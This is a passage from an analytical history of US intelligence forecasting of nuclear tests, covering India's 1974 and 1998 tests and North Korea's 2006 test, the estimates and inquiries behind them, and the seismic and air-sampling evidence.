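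Other Canadian officials disagreed with Gray at the time and put the preparation time at no more than a year. Miller Hudson, the science attaché at the American embassy in Ottawa, suggested that Sethna was cunning and technically skilled enough to have misled Gray easily. Sethna may have done so, or he may have opposed a test in March and later changed his mind or been overruled. Either way, Gray had formed his opinion by talking to the person with the most reason to hide the truth from him. Gray was right, however, that Sethna would lead the project if India went ahead.

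Canada's official position was more cautious than Gray's. In late March, its diplomats said that India was keeping its options open and that they had no evidence it intended to test. They added that India would find it "impossible" to go ahead without giving some sign. The British also reported no evidence that India had decided to test. These statements were probably true, but their value depended on whether Canada and Britain would have seen the evidence if it had existed. The Canadians assumed that they would have, but INR had argued in January that the Americans might well miss it.

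In April the Canadians asked to see the reports behind the January scare. The State Department refused and told them only that the reports had been numerous, consistent and apparently reliable. So Canada, which had the best contacts in India's nuclear establishment, could not compare the reports with what it knew.

The most accurate forecast came from Ryohei Murata, a diplomat at the Japanese embassy in Washington. In June 1972, in reply to a State Department request, he reported that the Indians had decided to test, that they could do so at any time, and that they would use the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. American diplomats followed up on his report and discounted it when they learned that his view was not the official position of Japan's Foreign Ministry. It was reasonable to check this, but it had little bearing on whether he was right, and it would have been more useful to ask how he knew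 about the desert.

George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme, conjectures that support in principle for a nuclear device was firm by late 1971, that concentrated work on the components began in spring 1972, and that Gandhi formally approved the final preparations in September 1972. If these dates are right, the January reports of an imminent test were wrong, but their sources may have had some basis for them. INR's suggestion in February that a decision might be years away looks more mistaken, since work on the components began that spring. Murata was nearly right about the decision and correct about the desert location.

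Perkovich's dates also suggest that officials were asking a poor question when they kept asking whether India had decided to test. If India decided in stages over most of a year, there may never have been a single order for an informant to report. An analyst who waited for evidence of one would have kept saying "no decision" while engineers made the parts.

### What "roughly even" meant

In July 1972 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked for a study of what an Indian test would mean for the United States. The intelligence agencies prepared a Special National Intelligence Estimate for the study, SNIE 31-72, dated 3 August. Its full text is in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), the briefing papers that Joseph Sisco of the State Department sent to the deputy secretary of state that autumn.

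The estimate is best known for the words "roughly even". The National Security Archive reads them as the odds that India had decided to test, and so do most short accounts. The text says something different. It gives even odds that India would carry out a test at some point in "the next several years". An event over several years can be an even bet and still be unlikely in any one of them. If "several" means four, and the chance is the same each year, then the chance in any single year is:

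1 − 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.16, or 16 per cent.

For the 21 months that passed before the test, the same assumptions give a probability of about 27 per cent. An official who read "roughly even" quickly could have been far more worried than the analysts intended, or could have decided that the matter could wait. American officials also switched between the two meanings. In September David Schneider, who ran the State Department's India desk, told British diplomats that the odds were about even that India would make a decision.

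The rest of the estimate is better than its reputation. The analysts expected India to test underground, to call the explosion peaceful, and to order and prepare it in secret. They thought foreign anger would not stop it, because repayments on old loans already took up more than half of India's aid. They judged the odds "high" that India would eventually join the nuclear powers, and described Gandhi's choice as "yes" or "not now". They also wrote that both the decision and the test could surprise the outside world, and that precise warning from intelligence was possible but not certain.

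Analysts wrongly expected India to follow a test by making a small number of usable bombs, and in a new estimate in August 1974 they again called a covert weapons programme likely. According to the National Security Archive, India did not take the basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s.

The post-mortem criticised SNIE 31-72 for its "waffling judgments". Only weeks earlier, *Indian Nuclear Capability and Intentions*, a cable of 30 May 1974 from the American embassy in New Delhi, had called the estimate "very good in retrospect" on India's intentions. Neither opinion is neutral, and the embassy had itself dismissed the prospect of an early test that January. The two could still both be right, because the embassy was praising the analysis of what India wanted and how it would respond to pressure, while the investigators wanted a firmer view of whether it would test.

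By the time the estimate appeared, forecasters had wrongly predicted a test at least three times: just before the elections of March 1971, at the Republic Day celebrations in January 1972 and around the Simla conference with Pakistan that June. The State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, the study Kissinger had requested, was ready on 1 September. It called the earlier reports false alarms and found no firm intelligence that Gandhi had approved a test. Schneider repeated this to the British on 21 September. If Perkovich is right, Gandhi gave her approval that same month.

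The study then lay on Kissinger's desk. In a briefing for a meeting on 4 October, Sisco told the deputy secretary that there was already a "substantial consensus" on India's capabilities and intentions, so it should not be necessary to dwell on them.

### Twenty quiet months

The investigators found that intelligence output on India's nuclear programme fell off from October 1972, the month of Sisco's briefing, until the test. Richard Shryock, who had much of the responsibility for the post-mortem programme, recalled in "The CIA's Post-Mortems" (1977), published in the agency's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that reporting was reasonably heavy before the estimate and almost ceased after it. In the last months before the test, intelligence publications ignored the possibility of one. The investigators wondered whether the agencies had relaxed because they felt they had done their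 duty by publishing an estimate, and Shryock says the answer was "a frustrating 'perhaps.'"

John Pinajian, a scientist from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, was the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India. In spring 1973 he was trying to carry out an experiment at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Bombay. The Indian commission had approved it, but the centre's director, Raja Ramanna, refused him access. Pinajian told the American consul, David Bane, that this and other signs suggested that India "may well have decided" to test. Bane reported this to Washington on 4 April. He called Pinajian's view subjective and impressionistic, but agreed that the Indians probably did not want an American poking around, and thought that a test before long would suit their political aims.

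A month later Pinajian got into the centre and noticed that the people responsible for experimental work were absent. The suspicion was correct, since Ramanna was directing the work on the device, but the evidence for it was thin. Relations between the two countries were bad, and an Indian laboratory had plenty of ordinary reasons to keep an American official at a distance. Still, Pinajian's observations were a good reason to check where the missing staff had gone or whether anything was happening in Rajasthan. The Secretary of State, William Rogers, asked for more information. The investigators later listed the consulate's report among the leads that the agencies should have taken into account.

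On 18 January 1974, four months before the test, the embassy in New Delhi told Washington that an early test had become less likely than in previous years, mainly because India's economy was worsening. The embassy also noted that there were no rumours like those of 1972, and admitted that it knew little about the debate inside the Indian government. Russell Jack Smith, the CIA's station chief in India and a former head of analysis at the agency, was one of the officials who approved the cable.

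Both arguments were weak, and the agencies could have seen this at the time. SNIE 31-72 had put the cost of a first test at 10 to 20 million dollars, against an Indian defence budget of 1.9 billion, so a poor economy could hardly make a test unaffordable. The economic argument therefore depended on India's fear of losing aid, which SNIE 31-72 had judged would inhibit India but not decisively deter it. The absence of rumours would have been reassuring only if the agencies had been collecting them as actively as in 1972.

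On the day of the test, the embassy sent a cable attributing it to the Gandhi government's need to offset domestic gloom. In January the embassy had treated India's economic trouble as a reason to wait, but in May it treated the resulting gloom as a reason to test. Either could have been true, but because economic trouble could so easily explain both outcomes, it should have had little effect on the January forecast.

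### The inquiry's explanations

The investigators put the low priority of the subject first. They found "no sense of urgency" in the agencies about whether India was preparing a test, and suggested that this might reflect policymakers' attitudes. Shryock remembered the investigators as rather timid on this point. The other documents support it more strongly than the investigators stated it. INR had complained about the priority two years earlier, Kissinger did not act on the study, and he and Nixon had little interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agencies had not written a general estimate on the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

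Washington's indifference is harder to excuse because its policy depended on timing. Sisco advised the deputy secretary to concentrate on influencing India before it made a nuclear decision, since the response to an explosion would depend on circumstances. That required knowing how close the decision was. In its study, however, the State Department rated American influence as marginal and warned that too visible an effort might hasten a test. Officials who believed this may have seen little use in a warning.

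The inquiry also found that intelligence collectors and analysts did not talk to each other enough. Analysts may also have assumed that the "other guy" was responsible for producing hard evidence of India's intentions. Outsiders cannot verify this, because it concerns what people in several offices believed about one another. But it is consistent with what happened to Pinajian's report, which reached the Secretary of State and had no apparent effect on the forecasts.

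The investigators also thought that the agencies had concentrated on India's capabilities and paid too little attention to its intentions. This is hard to accept for 1972, when officials in Washington, New Delhi and Ottawa spent the first half of the year arguing almost entirely about intentions. SNIE 31-72 has separate sections on the arguments for and against a test and on India's likely policy. The officials lacked inside information, which would have required recruiting somebody in the nuclear establishment or in Gandhi's small circle. The finding makes more sense as a criticism of the collectors. The inquiry recommended, in Shryock's words, that the "character and interests" of the human collectors change substantially, because once a country is technically ready, the decision to test is political.

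The most concrete failure concerned satellite photographs. Analysts had specifically requested pictures from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the American spy satellites, and the office had supplied them. But nobody asked the specialists at the National Photographic Interpretation Center to examine them. The National Security Archive infers that the satellites had photographed the Thar Desert and that a careful search might have found suspicious activity. The inference is plausible but remains a guess, because censors have deleted the inquiry's discussion of the pictures and left only the recommendation. The photographs may have shown the shaft at Pokhran or some other part of the desert, which covers some 200,000 square kilometres.

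According to the National Security Archive, the investigators preferred odds of 60–40 to the estimate's "roughly even". The estimate was referring to the chance of a test over several years, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they are, the difference is small, and a figure of 60 per cent instead of 50 seems unlikely to have made Kissinger pick up the study. A statement that India could be ready within months, with a list of signs to watch for, would probably have been more useful to him.

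### Was there anything to see?

Defenders of the agencies can argue that India gave them very little to find. SNIE 31-72 had argued before the test that only a small number of people, from the prime minister down to the technicians at the site, would need to know about one, and that security could be very tight. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of American nuclear intelligence, told the Indian newspaper DNA, in *CIA failed to warn of Indian N tests and how*, that the surprise was partly an American failure and partly a success for Indian security.

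The defence is strong on India's decision to test. Even the informant close to the prime minister's secretariat had not settled the matter in 1972, and satellite images could not have revealed Gandhi's approval that September.

The argument that India's preparations were hard to detect is weaker for the test site. The estimate had suggested that India would use a cave, a tunnel or a worked-out mine, any of which would have been easy to hide, and that drilling a vertical hole would probably take more than a year. India fired its device deep underground in open desert. An analysis by Milo Nordyke of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, included in Richelson (2006), *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, put the depth at 109 metres, in shale. Workers had to dig the hole, remove the rock, bring in equipment and lay cables. In March 1966, the State Department had already asked the New Delhi embassy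 to report activity in remote areas that might be the construction of a test site.

Analysts might not have found the site even if they had examined the pictures, because the Thar is very large and the Indians could have disguised the work. But the argument that there was nothing to see is weaker because nobody examined the pictures.

### Reforms without much effect

The inquiry recommended that nuclear proliferation receive a much higher priority. General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, also proposed a committee to plan collection against the countries most likely to develop nuclear weapons. By January 1975 the staff had listed nine actions taken in response to the recommendations, plus three more that censors have hidden. The nine covered informants, priorities and a check that interpreters looked at the photographs analysts had ordered.

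In October 1976 the same staff wrote a progress review, *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community*. The National Security Archive reads it as showing that the 1974 recommendations had had little impact. The officials who set priorities for collection and analysis still did not know how much the top policymakers cared about proliferation. John Deutch, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became Director of Central Intelligence, had separately questioned whether the agencies were adequately focused on it. Shryock, who had run the programme that produced the recommendations, wrote a year later that the effort to change collection had met "some success". He may have been thinking of the new procedures, while the reviewers were asking whether anyone had resolved the confusion about priorities.

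### The preparations of 1995 and 1998

In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a test at Pokhran. Washington protested, and many observers credit the protest with persuading India to call the test off. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a report for the US Congress, adds that the protest may have taught the Indians what the satellites could see. A government that acts on a warning often has to reveal how it knew, and India had time to use what it learned before its 1998 tests.

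The Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998 with a manifesto commitment to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". When American officials raised their opposition to testing in April, Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing the country's whole security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. A CIA paper of 13 April on the new government barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. India tested on 11 and 13 May. "We did not get it right. Period," said George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. Only a few senior Indian officials and ministers had known of the plan, and India had taken great care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily spot. The Americans were looking at the Pokhran test site regularly, but not constantly.

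Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out why. Jeremiah's report remains secret, but he described its conclusions at a press conference on 2 June. Analysts had refused to believe that the party would keep its promise, so he recommended bringing in outside experts to argue for unpopular hypotheses. The agencies also collected far more pictures than they could examine, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". He wanted better coordination between the agencies and better training for their staff.

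Richelson finds the explanations for the surprises of 1974 and 1998 strikingly similar, and both do include unexamined photographs and poor coordination. But the priority given to proliferation had changed. By 1998 it was among the American government's highest concerns. Analysts knew exactly which site to watch, and they had a public promise from India's party in power, which nobody had in 1974. Low priority may explain why the agencies missed the 1974 test, but raising the priority was not enough to catch the 1998 tests. Richelson suspects that India's earlier retreats had helped to convince analysts that it would hold back again, much as the false alarms of 1971 and 1972 had made officials sceptical before the 1974 test.

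### How far to trust the inquiry

Officials criticised in these post-mortems complained that the investigators had the advantage of hindsight. Shryock replied "Of course they had", since nobody can hold a post-mortem beforehand. This answer is fair for some of the findings on India. Intelligence output fell after October 1972 and nobody examined the photographs, and both would have been failings even if India had never tested.

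It is a poor answer for others. Murata and Pinajian look impressive because they turned out to be right. In 1972 an analyst had to weigh Murata, whose own ministry did not back him, against Gray, who had just come back from talking to the head of India's programme. Most sensible people would have preferred Gray. The investigators' figure of 60–40 is even more open to the charge of hindsight, because they worked it out after the explosion, when anyone would have found it difficult to arrive at 40–60.

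Post-mortems also start from failures. Of the reports that Shryock's unit produced between 1973 and 1975, only one dealt with a success, and it did not count as a post-mortem. Without studying successes, investigators cannot tell whether a fault caused a failure or was also present when warnings succeeded. For example, there may also have been a backlog of unexamined photographs in 1995, when satellites detected India's preparations in time.

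Colby's staff kept the investigators apart from the offices that collected and analysed intelligence, because readers had dismissed earlier reviews by those offices as self-serving. But the investigators still worked for the head of the system they were judging, and they criticised analysts bluntly while treating the White House with care. Shryock's account also needs some caution, since he wrote it from memory without access to the reports. For instance, he says the agencies had issued a general estimate on proliferation about a year and a half before the test. No such estimate seems to exist, and he probably meant SNIE 31-72.

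The political scientist Richard Betts doubts that such inquiries can do much. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that reorganisation cannot prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay, and that leaders are usually more to blame than analysts who overlook data. The review of 1976 and the surprise of 1998 are good evidence for his view. The photographs are evidence against it, because the government had already ordered and paid for them, and a failure to look at them is probably among the easiest problems for an intelligence agency to fix.

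## North Korea 2006: disputed assessments known from leaks and testimony

American intelligence agencies made mistakes over North Korea even though it was not a low priority. *North Korea Nuclear Goals* (Jehl and Sanger 2005), a New York Times article, cites a senior official who counted three National Intelligence Estimates on the country in 2002 alone. The agencies had regular satellite pictures but few, if any, spies, and they disagreed with each other for more than a decade.

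The key estimates, from 1993 to 2006, remain classified. Outsiders know about them from mostly anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, testimony to Congress, a few short public statements, and a history by Froscher, who led CIA analysis of foreign nuclear programmes and drew on published and declassified material. Testimony to Congress is more reliable than anonymous leaks because witnesses speak on the record and colleagues can correct them, while anonymous officials choose what to pass on and often have a policy to defend. Readers can follow the August 1964 estimate on China almost line by line, but for North Korea they usually have one leaked phrase without its caveats.

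### Did North Korea already have a bomb?

Until 1991 American analysts avoided saying that North Korea had a weapons programme. In July 1991 they estimated that it could have a plutonium device in two to five years, but they still wrote only that they "suspect" weapons work at some facilities. By December they assumed the programme existed. Froscher found nothing in the declassified record to explain the change. One of his guesses is that analysts had just learned how badly they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and did not want to repeat the mistake.

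Public warnings then became more urgent. In February 1992 Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, told a House committee that North Korea was a few months to a couple of years away from having a nuclear weapon. In early 1993 his successor, James Woolsey, testified that North Korea might already have enough material for a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Intent on Becoming a Nuclear Power, Experts Say*.

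In November 1993 the agencies completed their first National Intelligence Estimate on North Korea's nuclear programme, and officials leaked it within weeks. According to Deseret News' *Dilemma Deepens Over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (1993), the agencies saw a "better than even" chance that North Korea already had a bomb. The Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, and Senator Sam Nunn had publicly alluded to this conclusion in more ambiguous terms. According to The Independent's *N Korea has nuclear bombs, CIA alleges*, four other agencies supported the CIA's judgement, but the State Department did not. The dissent came from the department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR).

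Three officials who worked on North Korea policy at the time later wrote that the estimate amounted to "precision without accuracy", because nobody could know whether North Korea had a weapon. They had reason to dislike the estimate, since it helped critics of their policy, but the evidence does seem to have been thin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, North Korea had separated no more than about 10 kilograms of plutonium before 1994, which is enough for one bomb or perhaps two. It was also unclear whether anyone had turned the plutonium into a working device. A former senior official told Jehl and Sanger that the assessment was "one part intelligence, one part logic, one part educated guess."

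The estimate had some use, since a government has to plan on some probability, but it combined two uncertainties in a single phrase. An analyst who was 80 per cent sure that North Korea had the plutonium, and 65 per cent sure that it would have built a device if it did, would arrive at 52 per cent. Another analyst could reach the same figure with the two numbers reversed. Inspectors could have helped to settle only the doubt about plutonium.

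The agencies' wording then changed several times. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) compares their unclassified statements up to January 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Intelligence Agencies Clarify North Korea's Nuclear Capabilities* covers their later written answers to the Senate, and its *North Korean Capabilities Remain Unclear* covers INR's 2005 testimony.

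| Date | Kind of source | Position on North Korea's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to mid-2001 | Unclassified CIA reporting | Enough plutonium for at least one weapon, possibly two |
| November 1993 | Leaked estimate | Better than even chance that it had one or two |
| December 2001 | Unclassified version of an estimate | Agencies judged in the mid-1990s that it had produced one, possibly two |
| November 2002 | CIA paper for Congress | Has one or possibly two |
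| January 2003 | CIA report to Congress | Probably enough plutonium for at least one, possibly two |
| June 2003 | Written answer from the Defense Intelligence Agency | Has produced one, possibly two |
| August 2003 | Written answer from the CIA | Has produced one or two and validated the designs without a nuclear test |
| February 2005 | Testimony by the head of INR | No evidence that it has produced any |

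Having enough plutonium for a bomb is very different from having a bomb, yet the agencies switched from one claim to the other and back within fourteen months. Pollack points out that no senior official had claimed in public during the 1990s that North Korea possessed a weapon. The 1993 leak suggests that most agencies privately thought it probable, so the December 2001 wording had some basis. But that wording left out the odds and INR's dissent, so a reader would have taken a narrow majority judgement for a settled finding.

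### Was there a hidden site?

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, and the American agencies began to look for secret work elsewhere. Froscher considers this much harder than their earlier task of working out what a known plant could do, since they were now searching for plants that might not exist.

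The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was sure that North Korea was hiding nuclear work. Its director told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever agreement it signed. In 1998 the DIA judged that a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a copy of the plutonium facilities at Yongbyon.

Other analysts disagreed, and both sides' versions reached the press. McAllister's *More Nukes*, a short Time item about a suspected underground reactor, reported that some Clinton administration officials blamed the leaks on hard-liners who, they thought, wanted to turn Congress against the oil shipments. That may well have been the motive, but it doesn't show whether the reactor existed.

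After months of negotiation, North Korea let American inspectors into Kumchang-ri in return for 400,000 tons of food aid. The inspectors spent a week there in May 1999 and found neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant. The North Koreans had had time to remove equipment, but they could not easily have changed the shape of the caverns. The State Department concluded that the site was unsuitable for either a reactor or a reprocessing plant.

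Jehl and Sanger describe the episode as one of North Korea's clever deceptions, while Froscher blames the DIA's firm prior belief. Froscher's explanation is more convincing because neither account describes anything North Korea did to make the site look like a reactor, and the DIA had told Congress four years earlier what it expected to find.

The inspectors had settled the question for only one site. Arthur Brown, who had run the CIA's operations in Asia, told Jehl and Sanger that North Korea had hundreds or thousands of holes in the ground, "and we don't know what's in them." The DIA was also right that North Korea would not stop. While the agency was looking for a second reactor, North Korea was apparently acquiring centrifuge technology.

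### How far had uranium enrichment gone?

By the late 1990s American officials suspected that Pakistan was supplying North Korea with centrifuge technology, possibly in exchange for missiles. Robert Einhorn, then the State Department's senior official for nonproliferation, later called the early evidence "very, very spotty". It consisted largely of attempts to buy equipment that also had other uses.

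The assessment became firmer in 2002. In an unclassified paper for Congress that November, the CIA wrote that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001. The CIA also wrote that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year and could be fully operational "as soon as mid-decade". According to the Congressional Research Service, such a plant would need to produce more than 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, using thousands of centrifuges.

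James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, had already confronted the North Koreans in Pyongyang in October, without showing them specific evidence. He reported that a senior official, Kang Sok Ju, had acknowledged the programme. North Korea's foreign minister later said that Kang had claimed only that the country was entitled to one.

In December 2002 North Korea ended the inspections at Yongbyon, and outsiders could no longer see inside the buildings. Satellite images showed that the reactor had restarted, but gave no details of how it was running. They also showed trucks at the site in January 2003, but not whether the trucks were taking spent fuel to the reprocessing plant. Measurements of krypton-85 suggested that North Korea had reprocessed some fuel, but were largely inconclusive.

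Testimony provides the best public evidence of how confident the agencies were about the enrichment programme. In February 2007 Senator Jack Reed asked Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated intelligence on North Korea, whether the programme had progressed. DeTrani replied that the agencies had been highly confident in 2002 that North Korea was buying what it needed for large-scale production, but were now confident only "at the mid-confidence level" that the programme still existed. He soon issued a clarification changing this to "at least moderate confidence". In August the intelligence director's office told Congress that it did not know how far North Korea had got.

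The Congressional Research Service suggests that confidence may have fallen because North Korea was importing less, and foreign agencies can detect imports more easily than work inside the country. But a drop in purchases is poor evidence that a programme has stopped, because a government also stops buying parts when it has enough.

Physical samples did not settle the matter either. In 2007 North Korea handed over aluminium tubing to show that it had bought the material for other purposes, and American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on it. The traces could have come from a North Korean plant or been on the tubing when it arrived from abroad.

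In November 2010, North Korea showed a group of American visitors a new enrichment hall at Yongbyon. Their leader, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that it held 2,000 centrifuges. The North Koreans said it made fuel for a power reactor, but they could alter it to produce about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Many analysts had known that North Korea was working on enrichment, but the plant's size and sophistication still surprised them.

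In 2012 the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the disclosure confirmed long-standing assessments. It did confirm that the programme was real and that the projected scale was roughly right, but not the CIA's date. North Korea said it had built the hall in less than 20 months. American analysts thought this impossible without extensive earlier work or foreign help, and they suspected that other enrichment facilities existed. A plant may therefore have been running somewhere by the middle of the decade, though Hecker had earlier judged that there was little sign of industrial-scale enrichment.

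### Was a test coming? The false alarm of 2005

During 2004 American satellites photographed growing activity around a tunnel in the mountains of the Kilju region, in north-east North Korea. The White House feared a test before the presidential election and told the New York Times about the activity that October. Two more scares followed, in January 2005 and that spring. By then North Korea had declared itself a nuclear weapons state and shut down its reactor, which allowed it to remove more fuel.

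On 26 April 2005 a CIA official told a closed session of the Senate Intelligence Committee that the tunnelling was consistent with preparations for a test, but that a test was unlikely any time soon. Officials later described the session to Jehl and Sanger. The CIA presented this assessment as the view of all the agencies and did not mention that nuclear analysts at the Energy Department and the Pentagon were more worried. Those analysts thought the activity at the site was unprecedented, while the CIA and the State Department thought it was high but within the previous year's range.

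The analysts disagreed partly because they used different evidence. The DIA and the Energy Department relied mainly on satellite pictures, which they compared with test preparations in Pakistan and China. The CIA and INR gave more weight to politics. They argued that a test would anger China, North Korea's main supplier of food and fuel, and would use up North Korea's strongest threat. One government expert on testing was torn. Workers appeared to be refilling the tunnel, as they would to seal it before an explosion, but on balance he judged the activity a ruse.

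White House officials put the chance of an imminent test at low to "somewhat higher than low". But they gave allied governments and China a shorter briefing, mostly about the activity in the pictures, with little of the political analysis. It apparently contained the same facts that the Senate committee had heard, but not the reasons for doubt. Foreign officials got the impression that North Korea might test quite soon.

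American officials also told foreign diplomats informally that North Korea had built a reviewing stand for dignitaries to watch a nuclear test. The New York Times printed the claim on 6 May, and Pentagon officials repeated it to foreign newspapers. The claim was apparently a mistake. A senior official thought that somebody had misread a picture, and the claim never appeared in a formal assessment. Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, said there was "no there there". Some analysts had been looking for a stand because they had overlooked one before a North Korean missile test in 1998.

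On 13 May, South Korea's intelligence chief, Ko Young-koo, dismissed the reports of a tunnel and a viewing stand, according to the Arms Control Association. Two days later Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, said on television that the United States had seen activity consistent with possible preparations, but added, "We don't know for sure."

North Korea did not test in 2005, so the CIA's forecast was right. But its critics may have been right about the site, since North Korea tested in the mountains above Kilju 17 months later. Fear of China, the CIA's main reason for expecting no test, did not prevent the one in 2006. Activity at Kilju subsided in the summer of 2005. A senior nuclear intelligence official said this could mean that a bomb was in place, or that North Korea had staged the activity to get attention. If both activity and quiet at the site could mean that a test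 was near, analysts could not have predicted the date from pictures of it.

### The last weeks before the test

In early August 2006 American intelligence agencies saw suspicious vehicle movement at P'unggye-yok, an underground site in the north-east, and workers unloading large reels of cable. Such cable can connect an underground device to instruments outside. Officials told the White House, and ABC News' *N. Korea Appears to Be Preparing for Nuclear Test* (2006) had made the news public by 17 August. A senior State Department official said the agencies regarded a test as "a real possibility". Other officials cautioned that the evidence was not conclusive, and according to the report, similar activity the year before had not led to a test.

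North Korea announced on 3 October that it would test. The next day, in ABC News' *North Korea Likely to Test Nukes by Year's End* (2006), senior American officials said they did not think it was bluffing and feared that a test was likely before the end of the year. One said it could come "with little or no warning."

Two days later the forecasts were much more precise. Press reports collected in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal, Issue No. 531* (2006) show that American officials were considering Sunday 8 October, the ninth anniversary of Kim Jong Il's appointment as party leader, as a possible test date. Japan's vice foreign minister, Shotaro Yachi, said after meeting American officials that a test was possible that weekend.

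The explosion came at 10:35 on Monday morning in Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Test*. It was 9:35 on Sunday evening in Washington, so the forecast had the right date in Washington time. The forecast deserves only modest credit because North Korea had already announced the test, and forecasters had also chosen anniversaries in 1964 and 1972 that passed without a test.

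North Korea gave China brief notice of the test. According to the White House, as reported by UPI (2006), North Korea called Beijing at about 9 p.m. Washington time, and China told the American embassy. Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, heard at about 9:45 and President George W. Bush at about 9:52. The White House described this as a warning minutes before the test. If the times are right, the embassy may have heard before the explosion, but Rice heard about ten minutes after it. Arms Control Wonk's *NORKS Gave Beijing 20 Minutes Warning* (2006) quotes a think-tank analysis in which Chinese sources said that Beijing had 20 minutes' notice.

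### How air samples and seismic data confirmed it

The US Geological Survey measured the explosion at magnitude 4.2, and the international test-ban organisation in Vienna measured it at 4.0. Hayes and Kang (2006), in *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?*, converted these readings into explosive yield with a formula for underground tests in hard rock, where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

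M = 4.262 + 0.973 × log₁₀ Y

A seismic magnitude of 4.0 corresponds to a yield of about 0.5 kilotons, and 4.2 to about 0.9. A South Korean institute measured 3.58, which would correspond to 0.2 kilotons if it was using the same scale. That matches one reported American intelligence estimate of 200 tons, although the South Koreans put the yield at about half a kiloton. The conversion depends on the local rock, so none of these figures is exact, but all are below one kiloton.

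Russia's defence minister gave a much higher figure of 5 to 15 kilotons. North Korean officials had reportedly told Russia to expect the same range, so he may have been repeating their forecast. They reportedly told China to expect 4 kilotons.

Seismic waves can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but they cannot show whether the explosion was nuclear. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear*, North Korea could have faked a nuclear test of this size with a few dozen truckloads of ordinary explosive. Anonymous American officials initially told the Washington Times that the device's conventional explosives had gone off without producing a typical nuclear blast. By 10 October other intelligence officials were working on the assumption that the test was nuclear, according to newspaper reports in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's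 *CPC Outreach Journal, Issue No. 532* (2006).

The Pentagon sent aircraft along the North Korean coast to look for radioactivity. On 16 October the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006) announced in a two-sentence statement that air samples from 11 October contained radioactive debris, confirming that North Korea had conducted an underground nuclear explosion near P'unggye. The Office put the yield at less than a kiloton.

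A nuclear explosion produces radioactive forms of xenon, and some of this gas can escape through cracks in the rock. Sensors can detect tiny amounts, but aircraft have to collect the gas quickly because it soon decays. Krypton-85 lasts for years, but the air already contains so much that a small addition is hard to notice. The amount of gas downwind also depends on the rock and the weather, so Hayes and Kang argue that it can show whether a test was nuclear but is little help in estimating its size. The seismic readings were much better evidence for the yield.

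Anonymous officials told reporters that the device had used plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that particles from the bomb must have leaked and reached the aircraft. Hayes and Kang doubted that anyone could have collected plutonium from such a small underground test, although they agreed that the bomb almost certainly contained it. The officials may have had a sample or may have reasoned from the reactor at Yongbyon, much as their predecessors had reasoned from the supposed reactor at Baotou.

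The CIA's 2003 statement that North Korea had validated its designs without a nuclear test now looks too confident. If the North Koreans expected at least 4 kilotons and got less than one, something probably went wrong. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested that stray neutrons had started the chain reaction too early, blowing the plutonium apart before much of it could react. It is also possible that North Korea tested a different design from the ones the CIA had in mind. The test did not show whether North Korea had possessed a bomb in 1993.

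### The charge that analysts had called the threat a bluff

Three days after the test, the Washington Times (2006) reported that, according to unnamed Bush administration officials, the agencies' National Intelligence Estimate from several months earlier and at least two other secret reports were badly wrong. The officials said that some of the reports stated that North Korea had no nuclear weapons and, until recently, that it was bluffing about a test. The officials blamed Thomas Fingar, who had given INR's "no evidence" testimony in 2005 and was now the senior analyst in the intelligence director's office.

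Carl Kropf, a spokesman for that office, rejected the criticism, but the newspaper quotes him as saying only that the agencies had been "tracking this issue". Analysts can track an issue and still misjudge it, so his statement does not show whether the estimate called the threat a bluff.

Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, said he was not surprised by the test, given the intelligence reports he had seen. His statement carries more weight than an anonymous one because he gave his name and had access to the reports, but he made it after the explosion. He also thought that analysts had become "gun shy" since Iraq and would put caveats on everything. If the estimate was full of caveats, Hoekstra could have read it as a warning even if other officials were reassured by it.

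The accusation and the denial may both be partly true. The agencies may have called the threat a bluff early in 2006, but by mid-August officials were describing a test as a real possibility. The accusers also said that poor intelligence had left Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, unable to convince China's president that a test was imminent. That claim is weaker, because Abe went to Beijing on 8 October, five days after North Korea had announced the test and two days after the UN Security Council had warned against it.

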